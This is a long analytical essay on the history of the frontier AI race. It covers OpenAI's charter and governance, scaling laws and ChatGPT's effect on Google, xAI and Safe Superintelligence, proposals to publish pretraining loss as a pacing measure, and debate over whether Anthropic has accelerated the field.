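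In June Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where the right use was not obvious, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. DeepMind's founders had also wanted a small, trusted board to control AGI, and their plan differed from Altman's mainly in who would be on the board.

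Musk later told the interviewer Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman warning that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's first recruits "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the project.

Readers of the email archive disagree about what it proves. One argues that Musk greatly intensified a race in which DeepMind previously had no real competition. Another thinks Musk would have found some reason to build AGI himself no matter what Page had said, because people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it best.

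By 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it. Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI," and reminded him that he had feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis (quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). Altman testified in 2026 that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, Musk answered that maybe he should pass it to his children (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Musk left the board in February 2018.

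### The promise to stop competing

Two months later OpenAI published a charter that defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said that advocating for safety was not enough, and that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. No other frontier company has matched this promise.

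In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a company that intends to keep this promise has no enmity towards a careful leader, so the leader can be as careful as it likes. Keeping the promise would also add a second team's people and computers to the leader's safety work.

The problem with this promise is that OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough. The promise was also at risk within about a year, when OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft in 2019. Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI, put it at the top of a list of safety demands. Altman agreed to keep it, but Amodei then found that the draft deal let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. *OpenAI #16* quotes Amodei's recollection, as reported in The New Yorker, that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." This is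 Amodei's version, and he now runs a competitor.

OpenAI still cited the promise as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its 2023 statement of strategy, but it has never announced that it was acting on the promise. It came closest in November 2023, when, according to The Information, its board asked Amodei whether Anthropic would merge with OpenAI. Amodei declined, and the board was looking for someone to replace Altman rather than stepping aside for a rival that was about to succeed.

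In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI's new for-profit company adopt the charter as a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. But the company did not write the charter's promise to step aside into its certificate of incorporation, which would have made it legally binding, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Altman's *Our principles* (2026) leaves the promise out and says only that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026) takes this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside, though the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

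The charter's trigger may be close to being met. Hassabis, for one, expects AGI in two to three years. But the three leading companies are now nearly level, so OpenAI can always reply that no rival is clearly ahead. The charter seems to have been written for a race between one careful leader and one runner-up.

### GPT-2, Microsoft and the scaling laws

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. GPT-2 wrote more fluently than any earlier model. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce spam and fake news, so at first it released only a small version, then larger ones in May and August. In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

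Two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released their own copy in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The delay therefore kept such a model from the public for about six months, and the danger it was meant to prevent turned out to be small.

Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing each new level of capability so that society can adjust to it. This argument has some merit, because people learn about a technology's harms by using it. But it also lets every release count as a safety measure, which suits OpenAI's commercial interest in selling its models.

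In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the obvious way to pay for its computers was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus." Instead, OpenAI planned to license some of its technology to Microsoft and stay focused on AGI. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which became the most popular AI product to date.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, published in January 2020, showed why so much computing power was worth buying. It found that a model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text it has not seen, falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. If developers divide the computing power efficiently between model size and training, loss is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where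 C is the amount of computing, so ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Some of the trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range.

GPT-3 showed what a model could do after seemingly small improvements like this 11 percent. OpenAI announced it in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could often do a new task, such as translating or answering questions, after seeing a few examples in its instructions. By the end of 2021 Huawei, the South Korean company Naver, the Israeli start-up AI21, DeepMind, and Microsoft with Nvidia had all announced models of similar size or larger.

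OpenAI deserves much of the credit, or blame, for that. Google had invented the transformer, and researchers at Baidu had reported similar scaling trends in 2017, so someone would have put the two together. But Google, which had both the design and the computers, was not the first to invest heavily in scaling it up. OpenAI's researchers took a plausible idea, published a forecast of how much models would improve with more spending, and then confirmed it by training larger models.

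### ChatGPT and Google's response

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a version of its GPT-3.5 model trained on human preferences to hold a conversation. A million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

Google was cautious at first. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting in December, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because its reputation was at greater risk. But on 21 December *The New York Times* reported that management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had redirected several groups to respond to ChatGPT. A month later the paper described slides outlining more than 20 new AI products, faster reviews, and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept in a release. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin had come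 back to help.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March. The next month it merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Microsoft, meanwhile, had put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know "we made them dance," meaning Google.

Evidence of acceleration is rarely stronger than this. The order of events fits, the reports are based on internal documents, and Google changed its rules about risk as well as its schedule. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director and a researcher at Georgetown University, drew the same conclusion. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that referred to the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred. Altman was angry about the paper, and they quarrelled shortly before the board tried to remove him.

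The defence of ChatGPT's release is that a similar chatbot would have come out soon anyway. Google had shown LaMDA in 2021 and let some of the public try it from August 2022. DeepMind had Sparrow, and Anthropic had an unreleased early version of Claude. Two of LaMDA's inventors had left Google, and their start-up, Character.AI, opened its chatbots to the public that September. Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, two weeks before ChatGPT, and withdrew it after three days because it made things up. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because they feared that a rival would release a chatbot first.

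So somebody would probably have released a good chatbot in 2023 even without ChatGPT. It is less clear that this would have caused the same panic. Google had the technology but was holding it back, and a modest product from a start-up might not have led it to release its own. A reasonable guess is that ChatGPT brought the commercial race forward by some months, perhaps a year.

The defence is also weaker than it looks, because it ignores what OpenAI did before November 2022. Rivals had chatbots nearly ready partly because OpenAI had published the scaling laws, demonstrated GPT-3 and helped develop training on human preferences. OpenAI's earlier work is one reason others seemed about to take each next step.

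### Who controlled OpenAI

Being at the frontier cost more than a charity could raise. In an email that OpenAI published, Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors. So in 2019 it created a for-profit arm that it controlled. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and any returns beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

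That structure gave the nonprofit's board full legal power over the business, and on November 17, 2023, the board used it to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner later said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. *Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes his return to Microsoft and to a workforce OpenAI could not replace.

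A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development, so it would be wrong to describe the board as trying to stop a dangerous product. The episode still tested whether the nonprofit could overrule the business. The nonprofit had the formal power to do so, but its decision held for less than a week.

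OpenAI also reportedly broke a promise to provide computing power for safety research. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team never received close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Both leaders resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation found that OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams by 2026. OpenAI also faced questions in 2026 over an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

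In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into an ordinary public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a social purpose against profit, and to leave the nonprofit as a separate charity. It backed away from this plan in May 2025. Altman said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company," but that OpenAI did not want to be one (Fortune, 2025). The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain compares the new structure with the old one.

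| | 2019 to 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | In safety and security decisions |
| What the nonprofit controls | Management of the business | Safety and security decisions, and the choice of directors |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the cap | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares |

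The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the attorneys general can sue the nonprofit's directors if they neglect their duty. That is more outside supervision than OpenAI had in 2023. But all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the change, so they mostly supervise themselves. The nonprofit also gets its extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed.

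The wording of OpenAI's mission has also loosened. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, points out that it no longer includes the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates the removal to 2024, when OpenAI cut the statement from several sentences to one about benefiting all of humanity. Wording proves little by itself, and the charter still mentions safe AGI. The broken promise on computing power is better evidence because it included a specific number.

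### What the Musk verdict settled

Musk sued in 2024. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning the nonprofit's work into a business. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) summarises OpenAI's response that it could not have paid for advanced AI any other way and that Musk had once supported a commercial structure.

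On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to reject his claims. It found that he had missed the three-year deadline for bringing them and did not rule on whether they were true, Fortune (2026) reports. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

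The verdict means that Musk cannot use these claims to undo the restructuring unless he wins the appeal his lawyer says he will bring. It does not establish whether OpenAI kept to its mission. "There's no finding on breach of charitable trust," the lawyer told the Daily Journal. The jury also never decided whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or whether Musk had forfeited his claims by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival AI business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The attorneys general could still go to court over the mission, but they are more likely to enforce the restructuring's terms than to challenge it, because they had already chosen not to block it.

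### Distrust of OpenAI produces more competitors

OpenAI's founders entered the race because they distrusted Google, and people who came to distrust OpenAI then started rival companies. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Musk followed with xAI in 2023 and Sutskever with Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter calling on every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He announced xAI in July. Registering the company and signing the letter are consistent if he expected nobody to pause, but his signature would have been more credible if he had not been starting a laboratory himself.

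Musk has argued that xAI would be safe because an AI that cares about truth and wants to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, since people are an interesting part of the universe. This is a guess about how a curious machine would behave, and people have often been curious about animals without being kind to them. The argument also includes no method for giving an AI these motives or checking that it has them.

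xAI built quickly. It released a chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, and in 2024 it assembled one of the world's largest AI computing centres in Memphis, Tennessee. It has published the weights of some older models, so that anyone can run them. Musk's SpaceX took it over in February 2026. It has had more trouble with safety. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. xAI launched Grok 4 a day later without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish, though it released one the following month. Around the start of 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

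Outside assessors rate xAI poorly. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave xAI a D for safety and gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+. Musk was one of the institute's early donors, so it had no obvious reason to be hostile. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, had scored xAI's risk management at 18 percent. The highest score, Anthropic's, was only 35 percent.

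Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and then regretted it. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They described it as a "straight-shot" laboratory that would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that customers and deadlines could not push it to cut corners. They planned to improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The plan responds directly to what went wrong at OpenAI, but the founders did not explain how they would know that safety was ahead. The plan also gives the public no chance to learn from weaker systems first.

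By April 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion. Gross left for Meta that summer. By the end of 2025 the company had released no model or safety policy for assessors to grade. Sutskever had begun to doubt the plan. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now thought it more important to release AI gradually so that people could see what it could do, which is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment.

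Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a newcomer does the most harm when it is close behind the leader and distrusts it. Safe Superintelligence has so far put little visible pressure on anyone. xAI has exerted more, through its spending and competition for staff. It also sued OpenAI over trade secrets. A San Francisco judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to steal trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

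Distrust may also be hard to give up once a company depends on it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who left Anthropic in the summer of 2026, argues that a company which justifies its speed by saying it cannot trust others to lead has a reason to keep thinking badly of them, because a more charitable view would make its own acceleration harder to defend. Zarkesh was writing about Anthropic's view of Altman, but the argument applies just as well to what OpenAI's founders thought of Page and Hassabis.

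### Publishing the losses

OpenAI has helped to set norms too. It made staged release a familiar idea and was among the first companies to publish a frontier safety policy. Its boldest contribution came on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, which laboratories normally guard closely, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He conceded that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

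Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers measure its loss on text it has not seen, using the probability p it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to predicting a fair coin toss.

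The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on part of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They work at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the apparent acceleration might result from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that the test data are limited.

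Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits," based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a better way of checking a model's reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be.

In principle, this would show when a rival is holding back, which matters a great deal in the models of races. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thanks OpenAI for a disclosure made "at a real cost to itself," and Zarkesh calls it "a true olive branch."

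Sceptics point out that the measure might favour OpenAI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 69 on the same file, one that divides the file into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.69 per token, while one that divides it into 130 has a loss of 0.53. The second would appear further ahead and would reach a common limit sooner. OpenAI employees quickly replied that this was easy to correct and that they were not yet proposing a specific rule.

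A more serious objection is that a loss limit covers only pretraining. Developers then improve a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks well. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A laboratory that had reached the limit could put all its effort into reinforcement learning and meanwhile discover better training methods to use as soon as the limit rose.

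A developer could also cheat a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would do badly on a test of predicting ordinary text. They still think such a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down.

On 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI published its loss curve, Anthropic published its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that he is "responding in kind" to Pachocki. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the scaling-law research that OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI had disclosed something to its own disadvantage, and a rival did the same, giving OpenAI's example as its reason. Outside pressure helped, since the blog Don't Worry About the Vase had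 publicly called on Anthropic to follow. Pachocki had cited Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. But publishing a loss curve does not slow anyone down. Kaplan lists three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, and neither company had yet committed to such a limit.

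## Anthropic and the speed of the AI race

Kaplan had left OpenAI with Dario Amodei's group, which founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). The journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* (2025) covers the split, adds that the group distrusted Altman and wanted more control over how AI developed. The group was also in a hurry, and one member told Hao, "We're on a clock." The scaling laws that Kaplan and Amodei had helped discover implied that frontier models would keep getting more expensive to train, so a company that started too late might never catch up.

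Anthropic became the kind of distrustful newcomer that Armstrong and colleagues warn about in their model of a technology race. Its founders knew that racing was dangerous, and for the first few years they said they wanted to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. By November 2026, their newest model held the record on a prominent index of AI capabilities.

### The Claude that Anthropic did not release

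Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but did not release it then. Amodei said on an investor's podcast in February 2026 that the company had feared a release would "kick off an arms race." Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called the decision "very commercially expensive." Claude came out in March 2023. NDTV notes that competitors had already launched by then and Anthropic had lost its chance to lead the market.

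Amodei was explaining the decision almost four years later. The company's core views statement of March 2023 gave a compatible account, saying that Anthropic had preferred to use the early Claude for safety research and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That statement also came after ChatGPT, so neither account shows what the founders were thinking in 2022. Still, they did hold the model back, and they must have lost customers by doing so. The decision gained the world little time. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the commercial race might have begun a few months earlier, but OpenAI started it that November anyway.

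In 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" of the previous winter and that Google's reaction might matter ten times more than anything else. Google's "code red" supports his claim, since it was a response to ChatGPT and Anthropic had no product on the market at the time.

### What the founders had done at OpenAI

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the AI Safety Camp programme for new researchers, argues that Anthropic's founders did much to cause that acceleration before they left OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and four of Anthropic's founders helped write the scaling-laws paper.

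Ellen relies heavily on Hao's reporting about GPT-3. Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips. Researchers at the time thought a few dozen chips were a lot for one model, but Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build the largest model it could as fast as possible and then delay its release, so that it would have time to deal with the dangers. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to paying customers within months. DeepMind's founders had also planned to build a lead and use it to proceed cautiously, and in both cases the people who built the lead did not control what the company did with it.

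According to Hao, GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models and drew interest at Meta and in China, but executives did not make very large investments until they saw ChatGPT succeed. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. He offers no calculation and says his essay is not a balanced analysis. But if Google's leaders would not pool their computers for one giant model even after GPT-3, it is believable that such a product would have arrived more than a few months later without OpenAI.

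Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and later became an Anthropic trustee, has argued that early scaling made a sudden and disruptive leap in AI less likely. If developers had held back, chips would have kept improving, and somebody could later have made such a leap by using far more of them at once. Christiano guessed that avoiding this was worth more than all the extra work safety researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. Ellen replies that buying chips encourages manufacturers to make more, so early scaling does not use up a fixed surplus. Nvidia's growth since 2020 suggests Ellen is at least partly right.

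Ellen's evidence about GPT-3 counts against what the founders did at OpenAI, not against their decision to leave. When they left, OpenAI lost several of its leading experts on scaling, which may have slowed it down a little. To show that Anthropic itself accelerated the race, critics have to point to what it did after 2021.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

In public, Anthropic described how it intended to act but did not promise to stay behind its rivals. Amodei said on a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022 that the company shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than other organisations, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art." In its core views statement, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress."

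Several people heard something firmer in private. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for research but release only "second-best" ones, waiting for somebody else to move first. Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, reportedly understood the same thing. But one Anthropic employee wrote that he had studied the company's strategy before joining and never thought it ruled out advancing the state of the art.

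Anthropic told investors a different story in 2023. TechCrunch obtained a fundraising document in which the company planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up." Gwern pointed out that this need not contradict what he had been told, because a company can develop far better models than its competitors without releasing them. That is possible, but a start-up seeking billions of dollars would have had trouble explaining to investors why it planned to sell only the second-best product.

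Moskovitz and Gwern probably did not both misunderstand Amodei in the same way by chance. Either he said something close to what they remember and later changed his mind, or he spoke loosely enough for them to hear what they hoped. Either way, Anthropic benefited, because engineers who worried about AI were more willing to work for a company they thought was not racing. Anthropic did little to correct that impression.

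The question became a public argument in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version, Opus, outperformed competing models. One critic wrote that the company had misled people whether or not the claim was true, because it was either pushing the frontier or exaggerating. Defenders replied that Opus had barely moved the frontier. It came out almost a year after GPT-4 and was not much better, except on a test of graduate-level science questions. It also did worse than a GPT-4 update from November 2023. So Claude 3 probably accelerated the field very little. The release matters more because it was when Anthropic stopped presenting itself as a follower, without announcing a change of policy.

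By 2026 Anthropic was openly defending a place at the front of the AI race. After the White House published an accord on superintelligence that autumn, the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place." In a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that remark better, but he stood by the idea that a careful company has far more influence at the frontier.

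### Four routes to acceleration

Anthropic could have sped up the field by building more capable models than anyone else, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, giving rivals outputs to learn from, or using AI to develop AI faster. The quality of the evidence varies widely among these four.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, had scored 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a five-point gain would take a little over four months. Claude Fable 5.2 came out only about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so on this measure Anthropic moved the public frontier forward faster than the trend.

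The lead did not last long. On 17 November Epoch reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied Fable 5.2 on the index. Epoch also gave both models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. Fable did much better on these, by 17 points, so Anthropic may have had a larger lead in useful work than on the index.

Scores and release dates cannot show whether one company's actions caused another's. Companies spend months preparing a model, so OpenAI did not build GPT-6.2 Astra in response to a model released a few days earlier, although that release may have affected the launch date. All the leading companies also benefit from better chips, larger investments and published research, so they would have improved somewhat in step even if they had ignored one another. The index leaves out unreleased models. A record above the trend also does not show how soon another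 company would have reached the same score if Anthropic had never existed.

The order of releases is some evidence that Anthropic put competitive pressure on other developers. In October 2024 it became the first of the big developers to offer a model that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI released its Operator agent three months later. Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a programming agent, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex CLI in April and Google with Gemini CLI in June. OpenAI and Google had surely been working on agents already, so these dates may show only that Anthropic was slightly quicker. Zarkesh, who worked on training Claude to use computers, believes Anthropic pressured both companies to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. But Zarkesh was an insider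 at Anthropic, not at the companies that supposedly felt the pressure. Nobody has published anything about Anthropic comparable to the internal Google documents that followed ChatGPT.

Amodei's own theory of the race to the top, however, gives more reason to expect this pressure. If losing a few recruits can change how a company behaves, losing customers to a better programming agent should too. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was "beating OpenAI at its own game." Rivals that noticed Anthropic's safety practices probably noticed its sales too.

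Rivals can also learn from Claude directly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated China's AI progress this way. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Accounts differ on how much this helped. One American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

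The accusation concerned American models in general, and without Claude, Chinese companies could have used OpenAI's and Google's models instead. Anthropic's contribution is therefore only what Claude adds beyond those models, which would be greatest when Claude is clearly the best at something its competitors want, such as programming. Anthropic tries to limit the damage by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

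Using AI to build AI could be the most important route, because faster research also makes the next research tool arrive sooner. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it does not measure how much faster the company works. If that 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the company would finish its projects in 74 percent of the time, making it about 35 percent faster. The actual speedup could be lower, because people still have to check the work and experiments have to wait for computers, or higher, if Claude also helps with the work it does not lead.

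Outsiders disagree about whether Anthropic gets a larger speed-up from its own AI models than its rivals get from theirs. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, expected that Anthropic was getting a larger speed-up than OpenAI, because its best internal models seemed more helpful for engineering. A reader, who like the writer could not see inside both companies, objected that OpenAI's public models were better at difficult engineering and mathematics, and that Claude's strength was running for longer on routine tasks.

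There is good evidence that Anthropic has advanced the public frontier and uses Claude heavily to build the next version of Claude. This probably made its competitors move faster, but nobody has measured by how much.

### The case against Anthropic

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and left partly because of doubts that the world was better off with the company in it. The letter describes how Anthropic's leaders gradually changed their minds. They were at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement. Each step may not have looked like a betrayal, because anyone who believes that Anthropic is the most careful company has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Zarkesh was troubled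 by how strong an argument had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, also thought the staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race," according to Fortune (2026).

Zarkesh also fears that Anthropic's reliance on distrust of its rivals will damage negotiations as well as judgement. Any agreement to slow down will favour some companies over others and will have technical faults. Anthropic's staff could therefore always find a reasonable objection to a plan that would make them lose their lead, and they might not be able to tell whether concern for safety was their reason for objecting. Zarkesh admits underestimating the same kind of motivated reasoning until after leaving.

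One later event is evidence against this worry. When Zarkesh published the letter on 26 November, he doubted that Anthropic would find it easy to trust OpenAI. Eight days later, Kaplan responded to OpenAI's disclosure of its losses by publishing Anthropic's. That was a real concession, though much smaller than accepting a speed limit that helped a rival.

In the pseudonymous essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers a plan from Anthropic's behaviour. In this reading, the company intends to get as fast as it can to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and "burn its lead" on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It would then finish the job and gamble on a pivotal act, a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. Anthropic has not described its plan this way, and Amodei denies that the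 race to the top means beating unsafe developers to the finish.

The essay's strongest objection is that Anthropic would have hardly any lead to use for a pause. CA23 forecasts a lead of less than a month. The public record supports this, since OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index within about a week, although an unreleased model could give Anthropic a longer lead. In some of Gan's scenarios, a month's pause would lower the risk by a percentage point or two. But if Anthropic has brought the critical stage forward by more than a month, the pause would not make up for the lost time. Amodei could reply that a month near the critical stage is worth more than a month earlier on, but it would have to be worth far more for so short a pause to offset years of acceleration.

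CA23 also gives the strategy some credit. Few other detailed plans for reaching lasting safety exist. If the risk from misaligned AI were negligible, Anthropic's approach might even be the best available, because the main question would then be who ends up with the power. Commercial success gives the company influence over policy, and CA23 argues that Claude's everyday behaviour is clearly better than that of OpenAI's models.

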